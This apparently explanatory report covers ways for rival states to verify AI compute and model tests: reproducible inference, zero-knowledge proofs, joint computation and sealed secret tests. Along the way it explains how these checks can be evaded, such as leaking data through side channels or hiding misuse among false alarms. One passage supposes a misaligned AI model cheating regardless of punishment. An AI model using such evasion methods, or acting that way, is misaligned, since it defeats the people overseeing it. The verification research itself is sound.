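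This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and A controls all the answers. But it makes the design depend heavily on whether a second run can match the first exactly.

### Getting the same answer twice

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). A small difference in rounding can occasionally make a model produce a different word, which changes the rest of the answer.

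Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether these differences are truly random by running several well-known open models on rented Nvidia chips with two widely used, unmodified programs. Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit as long as the chip type, software, weight format, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same. This held even for different chips of the same type at different cloud companies. The one exception was certain routines for compressed models, in which parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

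Of these conditions, only the batch size normally changes while a model is in service, so A would have to record just one extra number each time the model runs and avoid the few routines that are truly random.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor, imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip, and predicts their results exactly. This matters for the sealed room, where the three clusters should be as different as possible but still have to produce identical answers. Most tests covered single parts of a model with 4 billion weights, although one covered a complete pass through it. Cankaya has not optimized the program for speed.

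*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports independent measurements on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that computers can search it. The measurements mostly agree with Cankaya's. Repeated runs gave identical results, but in several setups the results changed with the batch size or the type of processor. With one compressed format, however, the results shifted by up to 0.03 depending on which other inputs were in the batch. In that case, A would have to keep the whole batch rather than just record its size. Cankaya's draft allows for this, which takes more storage.

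Developers can also write software whose results don't depend on the batch size. Cankaya cites one version that reduced speed by about 20 percent, while the Chinese company DeepSeek claims almost no loss of speed for its V4 models.

The strongest objection to exact repetition came from a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where Cankaya invited criticism of the draft of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. The commenter argued that exact repetition requires every piece of software in the data center to behave identically at the same time. Any update can break this without warning, and much of the software is closed source. The commenter also expected both honest and forbidden work to move elsewhere if the rules made monitored machines slow and awkward to use.

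Cankaya replied that the usual programs for running finished models already give repeatable results. The commenter accepted this but said training is harder, because each step depends on all the earlier ones and B can't easily check a few steps in isolation. Cankaya had also called training a different problem, and suggested starting with deployed models and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. This limit is tolerable for the treaty in the example, because that treaty restricts which models A may deploy. A ban on training certain models would need much more than this.

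Another design doesn't need an exact match. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each token of the answer. Whatever it can't predict counts as possible hidden information, so B gets an upper limit on how much could have leaked instead of a yes or no.

### When cheating stops paying

Cankaya's draft aims to deter cheating rather than make it impossible. It assumes a covert adversary, a term from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell for a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Such a party won't cheat when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain.

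The two safeguards from the beginning have escape chances of 20 and 5 percent. If they are independent, the chance of escaping both is 1 percent. If a government would lose 100 units of whatever it cares about by being caught, its expected loss from cheating against both is 0.99 × 100 = 99 units.

B then gains by stealing any weights worth more than 99, because it keeps them even if it is caught. If A has to give up a forbidden model once B finds out, A gains by cheating only if the model is worth more than 9,900, because A benefits from it in only 1 percent of cases.

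| Safeguards | Chance of escape | Largest gain deterred if the cheat loses it when caught | Largest gain deterred if the cheat keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 percent one alone | 5% | 1,900 | 95 |
| Both, independent | 1% | 9,900 | 99 |
| Both, partly linked | 3% | about 3,200 | 97 |
| Both, with one shared flaw | 5% | 1,900 | 95 |

A second safeguard helps B a lot but does almost nothing to deter B from stealing, so A needs the splitters and the sealed room to prevent theft.

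The third row covers safeguards that are only partly independent. Suppose a cheat has a 5 percent chance of beating one safeguard and, if it does, a 60 percent chance of beating the other, instead of 20 percent. Its chance of beating both is then 3 percent (0.05 × 0.6).

Independence matters for the three clusters too. If an attacker had a 5 percent chance of corrupting each one independently, it would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of corrupting all three. Real devices are unlikely to be that independent. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program that students at two universities had written separately, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Aircraft and spacecraft have long compared the results of several computers, but mostly to catch accidental faults, and an attacker looks for a flaw that all the computers share.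 For this reason, Cankaya asks for different suppliers, hardware and software.

A government can also practice on a copy of the equipment and attack only once it has a method that works. Cankaya concedes this but points out that the method would have to defeat every layer at once, on every attempt.

One commenter on LessWrong noted that this kind of deterrence works only on an adversary that cares about the consequences of being caught. If the cheater were a misaligned AI model acting against the wishes of both states, the threat of punishment might not deter it.

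### Faults, false alarms and blame

Deterrence also depends on how B responds when two hashes differ. The cause could be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a bug in the checking software. A can cheat and blame the hardware if B accepts every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya compares this danger to the mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

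The checks that only compare hashes or weights should produce few false alarms. Rules about what a model may be used for, such as a ban on helping anyone build a biological weapon, are harder to check because somebody has to judge whether a conversation breaks them. Cankaya would give this job to other AI models, called inspector agents. Several commenters expected these agents to raise many false alarms. A cheat could then stop trying to avoid the checks and hide among the false alarms until B learned to ignore them.

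Suppose an inspector agent wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000. With 3,000 checks a day, B gets three false alarms a day, or about 1,100 a year. If A misuses the model in one request in 10,000, and the agent catches every case it sees, B gets roughly 110 more alarms a year. B could notice this 10 percent increase only if it knew the normal rate very precisely, and A could blame the increase on a change in what its customers were asking. A treaty that limits which models A may deploy, rather than how people use them, mostly avoids this problem.

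Repeating a failed check would help in some cases. If the fault occurred in the sealed room, it will probably disappear the second time, whereas a false record will fail again. But an honest record also fails every time if the fault occurred during the original computation, and each repetition gives a dishonest cluster another chance to leak a bit.

Cankaya wants the states to test the system thoroughly before they use it, so that they know its typical errors, and to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. The draft does not specify the details of these investigations. A commenter objected that this isn't purely a political matter, because the rate of false alarms limits what any investigation can establish. The same commenter thought engineers could probably work out how to record the traffic, but couldn't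 see what anyone would build to determine blame. Determining blame is the weakest part of the design, and better hardware would not fix it.

The records also cover only the data centers that B knows about. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, part of the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that A could build a secret data center, and that the states would at least need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it out of the design, considering it more a political problem than a technical one.

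### What exists in hardware

Nobody has yet built the complete system, the sealed room with its three clusters, or the tap that Cankaya and colleagues describe, but many of the parts have been on the market for years. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic in Frankfurt. In 2020, researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable network switch that could handle links of 100 gigabits per second. A treaty would probably need a warden whose functions are fixed in its circuits so that nobody could reprogram it, but Cankaya knows of none.

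Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their design in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries about 2,500 times as much. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Storage looks affordable even under very wasteful assumptions. A data center with 100,000 chips would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, and the disks to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

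Memory wiping is at an earlier stage. It is meant to show that A's machines hold no undeclared model or data. B fills all of a machine's memory with random numbers, then asks for the numbers at random positions and times the replies. A machine that has kept something else in its memory must fetch the missing numbers from elsewhere, which takes longer. Reading from its own memory takes roughly 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no experiment that has used this difference over a network to tell one server's memory from another's.

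The engineering company Amodo Design has tried the wiping step on Nvidia's H200 chips. From these tests, samdorey estimates in *Memory Wipes* that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, almost all of it spent writing to the slow disks. Without the disks, it would take about 43 minutes. B could hardly ask for a day-long wipe often, but if B skips the disks, A can hide a model on them.

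Another way to look for hidden work is to compare a data center's electricity use with its declared computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) points out that even a fully trustworthy power meter can't confirm that the declared computation took place. B would still need to repeat a sample of the work.

The least developed part is suppressing physical leaks, such as radio signals or small fluctuations on the power line. Cankaya surveyed the possible defenses and recommends radio jamming and power filters, but nobody has shown that the proposed type of jamming works for this purpose. The best existing power filters are specialized products that workers assemble and test largely by hand.

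Cankaya aims to keep such leaks from the data center below a few thousand bits per second, since eliminating them is much harder. At 1,000 bits per second, A would need more than 250 years to send out a terabyte of weights. But it could send out about 11 megabytes of text a day, or several thousand pages, which might be all that A wants from a forbidden model.

Almost none of this equipment has been tested against a determined attacker. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds verification hardware and another tries to break it. The company says a review by Amodo Design ranks this kind of testing among the least developed parts of the field. Cankaya's draft also leaves open some basic questions about installation, including how to power the sealed room and how B's device could raise an alarm from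 inside a building that A controls.

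## Proofs and joint computation that need no trusted equipment

A zero-knowledge proof would let states A and B do without a shared machine. A runs its own software on its own computers and sends B a file. B checks the file with a program it wrote, on a computer it chose. If the check succeeds, B knows that the agreed computation gives the stated result for the data A has committed to, whatever chips A used. The physicists who used preloaded detectors to compare warheads borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof.

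*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties that such a proof needs:

- Completeness means that B accepts if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure.
- Soundness means that A can't get B to accept a false statement, except with a negligible chance.
- Zero knowledge means that B learns nothing except that the statement is true.

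Soundness protects B from accepting a false claim, and zero knowledge keeps A's weights secret. Completeness, which ensures that an honest state's proof is accepted, matters to both because a rejected proof would look like cheating.

### Checking a sum at one random point

A language model spends most of its time multiplying weights by inputs and adding up the products. Suppose a toy model has the weights 2 and 5 and receives the inputs 4 and 1, so the result is 2 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 13. A has committed to the weights and wants to prove the 13:

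1. A finds the straight line that equals 2 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1, which is 2 + 3x. The line for the inputs is 4 − 3x. A multiplies the two and sends B the result, 8 + 6x − 9x².
2. B puts in x = 0 and gets 8, then x = 1 and gets 5. These add up to 13, as A claimed.
3. B still doesn't know whether the formula came from the committed weights. It picks a random number, say 10, and the formula gives −832.
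4. A opens its commitment at that one point, which shows that the line for the weights equals 32 there. B knows the inputs, so it can work out that their line equals −26. Since 32 × −26 = −832, B accepts.

To claim 14 instead, A would have to send a different formula. Two different formulas of this kind agree at two points at most, so if B picks from a million numbers, A's chance of escaping detection is no more than 2 in a million. This bound holds only if A doesn't know B's number in advance. If A knew that B would pick 10, it could send 18 − 15x − 7x², which adds up to 14 and also gives −832 at x = 10.

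This method is called sumcheck. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), doubling the number of terms adds only one round, so a sum of about a million products takes 20 rounds. For steps that aren't sums of products, A proves that every input-output pair it used appears in an agreed table.

The toy version is sound but not zero-knowledge, because B learns that the line for the weights equals 32 at 10, which is one equation about A's secret. Zero-knowledge systems use random numbers to hide such values. Sable, a proof system for language models, doesn't hide them, and Solberg (2026) warns in *Sable* that such proofs would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses. At one proof per question, that is 20 tests of 1,000 questions each.

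### Proving a score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how a developer could prove the test score of a model with secret weights. For the test of weapons knowledge, the procedure would be:

1. A and B agree on the exact program, including how the model rounds numbers, how it picks each word and how many correct answers are too many.
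2. A commits to the weights.
3. B sends A the questions and the answer key.
4. A runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights score below the threshold on these questions.
5. B checks the proof.
6. After deployment, B buys access like any other customer, asks a question, and demands a proof that the answer came from the same weights.

A can answer the customer immediately in step 6 and compute the proof later, so proving doesn't slow down the service. But if the model picks its words partly at random, A could rerun the test until the model happens to do badly, so the random numbers must come from a seed that A didn't choose.

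A also has to decide how much to show in step 4. Sending a separate proof for each answer takes the least computing, but B then sees all the answers and can search them for other weaknesses. South and colleagues describe an additional proof that releases only the score. It takes more computing, and somebody has to check the extra program. In both cases, their system reveals the model's general architecture.

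These proofs use up B's questions. A's computers need the questions to compute the proof, so A sees every one. A could train a model to fail questions it has already seen, so B can safely use each question only once, and only after A has committed to a model. A could also withdraw a model after seeing the questions, retrain it and commit again, so B needs a new set after every withdrawal. Twenty attempts with 1,000 questions each would use 20,000 questions, and the sets would have to be equally difficult for the threshold to mean the same thing each time.

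A also retains any dangerous information that the questions contain. Proofs therefore suit tests that B can easily produce and safely disclose, and tests of weapons knowledge are among the least suitable.

### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation hides each state's inputs from the other. Each state splits each of its secret numbers into random-looking shares and gives one share to the other state. Both then compute on the shares they hold, using their own machines, and combine only their shares of the final result.

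Suppose the states keep only the last two digits of every number. A splits its weight, 7, into 45, which it keeps, and 62, which it sends to B (45 + 62 = 107, so the last two digits are 07). B splits its input, 5, into 81, which it keeps, and 24, which it sends to A. Neither state can work out the other's number from the share it receives. Each state then adds the two shares it holds. A gets 45 + 24 = 69, and B gets 62 + 81 = 143, which it shortens to 43. Adding these results gives 112, which shortens to 12, the sum of 7 and 5.

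Multiplication is harder because the states first have to prepare shares of three random numbers that neither of them knows, the third being the product of the other two, for example 3, 8 and 24. To multiply 7 by 5, they reveal only the differences 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 8 = −3. They then use their shares to compute 24 + 4 × 8 − 3 × 3 − 4 × 3, which is 35. The differences reveal nothing about the 7 or the 5, because the states use the random numbers only once.

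Every multiplication needs such preparation and an exchange of messages, although the states can bundle many multiplications together. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead to communication between the parties. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports about five minutes per token for PUMA, the first system of this type to run a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, 1,000 one-token answers would take three and a half days, and 1,000 answers of 200 tokens would take nearly two years. Most other tests have used far smaller models.

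PUMA also divides the work among three parties and assumes they are semi-honest, meaning they follow the procedure but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) points out that the method normally relies on the parties not colluding. Two rivals are unlikely to collude, but a third state could pool its shares with A's and reconstruct B's questions.

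Rival states can't assume semi-honest behavior either. In the example, A could add 1 to its last share and turn the 35 into 36 without B noticing. Stronger protocols give every shared number a tag, which is the number multiplied by a secret key that neither state knows. If the key is 11, A would have to raise the tag by 11 to hide the change, but A doesn't know the key, and real keys are far too long to guess.

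The tags roughly double the amount of data, and preparing the random numbers takes much more work when either side may cheat. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates that training an eight-layer image network with protection against active cheating might require the parties to exchange up to 5 petabytes, costing $450,000 in network fees. This estimate is only a loose guide to a language model test, which involves no training but a far larger network.

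Even the stronger protocols only force A to compute correctly on the inputs it chooses, so the joint program must also check that the weights match A's commitment. Either state can still quit after seeing the result but before the other sees it, and no two-party protocol can completely prevent this.

### The cost of a proof

The time needed to produce proofs has fallen much faster than the time needed for joint computation. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single token from nanoGPT, a toy language model with 250,000 weights. Two years later, *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reported 14 seconds for a nanoGPT of the same size on a laptop.

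In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues published zkLLM, which can prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. A model normally makes one pass per token, and *DiFR* (2025) estimates that proving each pass separately would take about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. Newer systems prove all the tokens of an answer together.

The measurements below are only roughly comparable because they come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work. The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Those for the 70-billion-weight model come from *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), in which Lim and Yong proved only part of the computation.

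| System | Source | Weights in model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl | South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 s for one token | 0.7 MB | 2.7 s | Yes |
| zkLLM | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | 388 s for one pass | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Sampled proofs | Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 1,259 s for 5 of 163 parts | 4.34 MiB | 46 s | No |
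| Sable | Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | No |

FlashProve, from Anthropic, is probably the most relevant system for the treaty. Solberg reports that it hides the weights and has proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100, it handles about 111 tokens per second in blocks of 1,024, and each proof is about 18.8 MB. By default, it proves only the single most likely next token, which is enough for a multiple-choice question. At that speed, 1,000 questions that each filled a block would take about two and a half hours on one chip and produce 19 GB of proofs. Hiding the individual answers would require the further proof that South and colleagues describe.

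A state could easily do this for an occasional test, but proving every answer of a public service would be much harder. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to process the same text. The company Attestable claims 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company hasn't named its proof system or published anything that would let others repeat the measurement.

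Proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs need exact whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits. A proof also has to account for every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which proving one small training step on a model with 7 billion weights took 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, although not all at once.

The need for whole numbers also means that A's proof covers a converted version of its model, not the original. Solberg's converted version of a 32-billion-weight model picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. Converted versions of two other models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test. As with the compressed model in the enclave, the difference could decide a close verdict, so A would have to deploy the converted version or accept a safety margin around the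 threshold. Song proposes checking samples of the original calculation, with a tolerance for rounding. With the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

Proving only a sample takes less computation but is much weaker. Lim and Yong divided their model into 163 parts and proved the two ends and three random parts in between. If one of the other 161 parts is false, a check has only a 1.9 percent chance of finding it, and it takes 160 independent checks to reach 95 percent. Many systems derive the random choice from a hash of A's own commitments, so that anyone can check the proof later. A can then keep changing its commitments until the sample misses the false part. On a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. B can prevent this by choosing the sample after A has committed.

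### What the states still have to check

The two states still share the description of the rule, and an error there can make a valid proof worthless. For example, numbers in proof systems wrap around, like the hours on a clock. If they wrap around at 97, a model with 100 correct answers gets a score of 3 and passes a rule that requires a score below 50. Sable's numbers wrap around at about 2.1 billion, and a single step in a large model can produce sums of more than 500 million. Solberg therefore proves for each type of operation that the numbers don't wrap around.

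Lim and Yong distinguish between whether a proof system is sound and whether the program expresses the intended rule. In their own code, one step accepts a range of approximate values, and they haven't shown that every value in that range leads to the same answer. Tests with honest data wouldn't reveal such a gap, because only a cheat would exploit it.

Bugs in the proof software are easier to contain, because each state relies mostly on its own software. A bug in A's program may leak A's weights or produce a proof that B rejects, while a bug in B's program may make B accept a false proof. But A should never use a proving program from B. The random numbers that hide the weights allow many valid proofs, as in Simmons's signatures, so a rigged program could leak the weights through its choice of proof.

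Both states also depend on the underlying mathematics being correct. In 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind the digital currency Zcash, found an error in the published design of the proof system Zcash used. Experts had missed the error for years, and anyone who noticed it could have created counterfeit coins. Anthropic has had a computer check the proofs of FlashProve's protocol, according to Solberg, but has only tested the programs that carry it out.

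Some proof systems, including those of South and colleagues and of Lim and Yong, need a trusted setup. Somebody picks a secret number, uses it to compute a public file that everyone needs, and then destroys the number. Anyone who keeps the number can prove false statements, much as A could in the toy example if it knew that B would pick 10. Lim and Yong generated their own file for testing and warn that it isn't secure against whoever made it.

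Rivals can solve this problem fairly easily. Many people can create the file together, each adding a secret, and the file is safe if at least one of them destroys theirs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could use a file with more than 75 contributors. If A and B both contribute, each has to trust only itself. Systems that build their commitments from hashes, such as Sable, don't need a secret number.

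No proof of this kind can rule out that A also runs a stronger model elsewhere. Similarly, Song notes that a proof shows only that the provider has a valid record of the computation, not which chip performed it or when. The random checks in step 6 cover the service B can reach, but not a model that A keeps for its own military.

Training raises the same problem, and proving it costs far more. In a scheme by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, developers commit to their training data and prove each training step, and outsiders can then ask for proofs about the data. Checking a small image model's training data for copyrighted pictures cost $108. For the largest models, Baker and colleagues estimate that proofs would add about 500,000 times the cost of training (cited in Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*).

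Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they could reduce the burden on training to less than 10 percent by proving only random samples, and could have a working demonstration in about three years. They haven't measured the burden, and they list 13 unsolved problems. Their design also needs network taps, because without them A could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place. The taps make the states depend again on equipment inside A's data center.

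## Checking secret tests without revealing them

With a proof system, A sees every question that B asks. A sealed machine hides B's questions, so A can't train its model to fail them, but it also lets B ask the model about anything. Harack and colleagues give the example of a camouflage pattern. If the model doesn't recognize the pattern, B learns that it can use it to hide its vehicles from the model.

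Harack and colleagues recommend building the checking system in the open but keeping at least some of the test content private. They think major states should each hold tests that they never reveal to anyone. A state then needs another way to find out what another state's secret test is for. Harack and colleagues list five ideas, with only a few sentences on each, and leave a robust solution to later work.

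### Mutual privacy

AI companies have a milder version of this conflict with the outside experts who test their models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call it the mutual privacy problem. They define it as a situation in which each party wants some of the information that the other wants to keep from it.

Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information, so a solution may be possible. A needs only a good reason to believe that the questions are about weapons, and somebody might be able to provide one without showing A the questions.

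B has good reason to want secrecy, because models often learn test questions even when nobody intends to cheat. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test examples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models just by testing the models on them.

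Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators may also have to hide their methods. Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognized an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. The researchers suggest that the company could hardly have done this without knowing the detailed test procedure. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the model. Knowing how the evaluator scores the test can also be enough to cheat. If A knows that B will measure only the share of dangerous requests that a safety filter catches, A can set the filter to block almost everything.

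Bucknall and colleagues also answer two objections to secret tests. The first is that the public should be able to scrutinize a test, since outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they can't see. They find this compelling and suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, or that only tests touching on national security should stay private. The second is that developers can help evaluators who share their methods. Anthropic's staff wrote after an early audit that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead tell the evaluators more about the model. The second objection matters little between rival states, because A doesn't want to help B find weaknesses. The first matters more, because a badly written secret test could wrongly identify an honest state as a violator.

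In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues found that nearly all proposals for private testing protected the developer and neglected the evaluator. The Google trial in 2026 protected the evaluator much better, because Google never saw the questions. But in the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the model's owner never checks what the hidden questions are about. AVERI's staff also decrypted and judged the model's answers. Google could accept this from a nonprofit it had chosen to work with. With the same procedure in the treaty, B's staff could put the camouflage question to A's model and read the full answer.

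### What a verdict can reveal

A one-bit verdict of "pass" or "fail" is enough to answer the camouflage question, and releasing nothing else protects the weights very well. A thousand verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, while a model with 100 billion weights takes up 800 billion bits at one byte per weight. At 1,000 tests a day, B would need about two million years to copy the model this way.

B would have to build the test carefully to get that answer. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the verdict is "fail" if the model answers more than 500 correctly. B includes 500 questions so easy that every model gets them right, 499 questions with an absurd answer in the key so that every model gets them wrong, and one question about the camouflage pattern. A model scores 501 and fails if it recognizes the pattern, and otherwise scores 500 and passes. The verdict has nothing to do with weapons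 knowledge, but someone who sees only the verdict can't detect that.

If the machine released the score instead of the verdict, B's task would be easier. A number from 0 to 1,000 carries almost 10 bits, and B wouldn't have to balance the test so exactly.

B learns very little from one stray question in a genuine test. That question changes the verdict only if the model gets exactly 500 of the other 999 questions right. Even for a model with a 50 percent chance on each question, this happens only about 2.5 percent of the time, and B wouldn't know whether it had happened. To get a clear answer, B has to find out in advance how A's model will answer the other questions, or distort the test in a way that A could look for.

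### Four ways to examine a hidden test

The simplest of the five ideas is to let people from neutral states or institutions read the questions. A and B choose the reviewers together. The reviewers work in a closed facility, compare each question with B's declared purpose, and report only whether the test fits. At a minute per question, one person could read 1,000 questions in about 17 hours. Reviewers would immediately notice 500 trivial questions, 499 absurd answers or a picture of a tank.

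Neutral reviewers would be less likely to notice a question with two purposes. For example, A's military laboratory might be the only one to have worked out the answer to a genuine question about stabilizing a nerve agent. If the model gives that answer, B learns that A trained it on the laboratory's files. A reviewer could recognize the second purpose only by knowing A's secrets as well as B's. Reviewers also remember what they have read, and either state could recruit one. Bucknall and colleagues add that a neutral intermediary would be politically difficult even for companies, because the model's owner would have to give up some control.

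A program can do part of the reviewers' work. Harack and colleagues suggest developing public meta-evaluations, which check whether a test measures what its owner declared. The states publish the program and its data, and the machine runs it on B's questions and releases only whether they pass. One meta-evaluation might sort the questions by subject and reject the test if too many aren't about weapons. Another might give the questions to a few public models whose knowledge of weapons is already established, and check that the more knowledgeable models score higher. The rigged test would fail this check because it gives nearly every model the same score.

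B can also run a public meta-evaluation at home and keep adjusting its test until the test passes. Harack and colleagues accept that a sophisticated state could get around such checks, but expect them to make doing so harder and more expensive. The checks probably work best against crude espionage and honest mistakes, such as errors in an answer key.

Many states could also write private tests for the same purpose, so that the machine can compare them. Suppose five states do this and the machine runs all five tests on three public models. The models score about 30, 45 and 60 percent on four of the tests, but all three score about 50 percent on B's. This doesn't prove that B is spying, but it gives A a reason to ask for a closer look. Harack and colleagues would let such a disagreement trigger a more thorough examination of the tests. B can't prepare for this comparison as easily as for a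 public check, because it doesn't know the other states' questions.

But tests can disagree for innocent reasons. B may have better biologists than the others, and its test may be the only one that measures the real danger. One camouflage question in 1,000 changes a score by only 0.1 percentage points, far too little to stand out. If the other four states are B's allies, their tests may share its hidden purpose.

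The machine can also replace parts of B's test with open parts and check whether the result changes. This requires B to declare precisely how the test works. The machine might replace a random half of the questions with openly developed ones of the same type and difficulty, or replace B's scoring program with an open one that follows the same declared rules. If the results differ sharply, the declaration is probably false.

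This is most useful when B hides some of its scoring code. Trask and colleagues would also restrict this code to approved functions, but the code could still count the camouflage question 500 times, because the result leaves the machine as an ordinary verdict. An open scoring program would count the question once, so the two scores would differ by 499.

Exchanging questions works less well. Models may have seen the open questions during training and so do better on them. If the machine happens to remove the camouflage question from a genuine test, the score hardly changes. Repeating the test many times would at least be quick. On an H100 in confidential mode, Rajore and colleagues measured 0.054 seconds per example for a model with 7 billion weights, about 1 percent more than without the protection. At that speed, a test with 1,000 questions would take less than a minute.

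### Committing to the test first

Harack and colleagues' last idea is for B to commit to its test before A reveals which checks it wants to run, which makes it harder for B to prepare for them. A and B swap their usual roles here, because B has to show that its secret is what it claims, and A does the checking.

*TRUCE* adds a useful detail. Rajore and colleagues were concerned with the quality of secret benchmarks rather than espionage, and they have the owner commit to each question separately. An auditor can then pick some at random and ask the owner to open only those. Combining the two ideas gives this procedure for the test of weapons knowledge:

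| Step | What A sees | What B sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B declares the form of the test | 1,100 text questions on weapons of mass destruction, with four answers each. The machine will use 1,000 of them, and more than 500 correct answers is a fail | Its own questions and answer key |
| 2. A commits to the weights, and B commits to each question with its answer | 1,100 hashes | One hash |
| 3. A reveals its checks, and B reads their code | Which checks B accepts | The code of every check |
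| 4. The machine compares the questions with the hashes and runs the accepted checks | Pass or fail for each check | The same |
| 5. A and B draw 100 questions at random, and B opens them | Those 100 questions and their answers | Which 100 A has seen |
| 6. The machine puts the other 1,000 questions to A's model | The verdict | The verdict |
| 7. The machine erases its memory | Nothing new | Nothing new |

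In step 3, A might propose two checks. The first confirms that every question is plain text, at most 100 words long, with four possible answers, which rules out pictures of tanks. The second puts the questions to a small public model with almost no knowledge of weapons. It should get about a quarter of them right by guessing, or 275, so A and B agree to accept a score from 230 to 320. If B has scaled up the rigged test to include 550 easy questions, even the small model scores at least 550, and the check fails.

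The order of the steps matters. If B had known about the small model beforehand, it could have chosen questions that this model gets wrong but A's model gets right. A also has to commit to its weights before it sees any questions in step 5, or it could retrain its model on them.

Some checks are impossible because of what they would reveal. A would like to search the questions for the names of its secret military projects, but B reads the code in step 3 and would see the names there. B would refuse to let A check whether any question mentions a particular strain of anthrax, because A would learn from the result what B's scientists know.

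Rajore and colleagues calculate that if only 95 percent of a test's questions are good, the chance that the 100 random ones B opens in step 5 are all good is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. Finding 100 good questions is therefore strong evidence that the test is not badly distorted. It is only weak evidence that the test has no bad questions at all, because a single bad question has a 1 in 11 chance of being among those B opens.

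Suppose B knows this and writes a test that passes every check. B has learned from an intelligence source how A's model will answer 1,099 genuine questions, and has balanced them so that 550 answers are right and 549 are wrong. The remaining question describes the camouflage in words. B has about a 9 percent chance of having to open that question in front of A. If it stays in the test, randomly removing 100 other questions will usually upset the balance, so the camouflage question won't decide the verdict. The chance that it stays in and decides the verdict is about 8 percent.

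B is therefore slightly more likely to be exposed than to learn anything, even with near-perfect knowledge of A's model. This may well deter a government that would lose a lot by exposure, but it wouldn't deter one that wanted the answer badly enough. The calculation also assumes that A will recognize the question as espionage, which is doubtful for questions with two purposes.

The procedure uses up questions and checks. As with proofs, B can't safely reuse the 100 questions that A has seen, so the states might prefer to show them to neutral reviewers instead. Once B has read a check's code, it can design its next test to pass that check, so each check can surprise its target only once, as Harack and colleagues point out. They suggest that an agreement could subject every committed test to any check the other side invents later. B would then have to worry about its old tests for years, although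 it might also fear that the later checks were attempts to extract its questions.

### Refusing a test

If no check has satisfied A, its last protection is its right to refuse the test. But refusing would harm A politically. Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume that an uncooperative state has broken the rules, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or an agreement could make refusal itself a violation of procedure.

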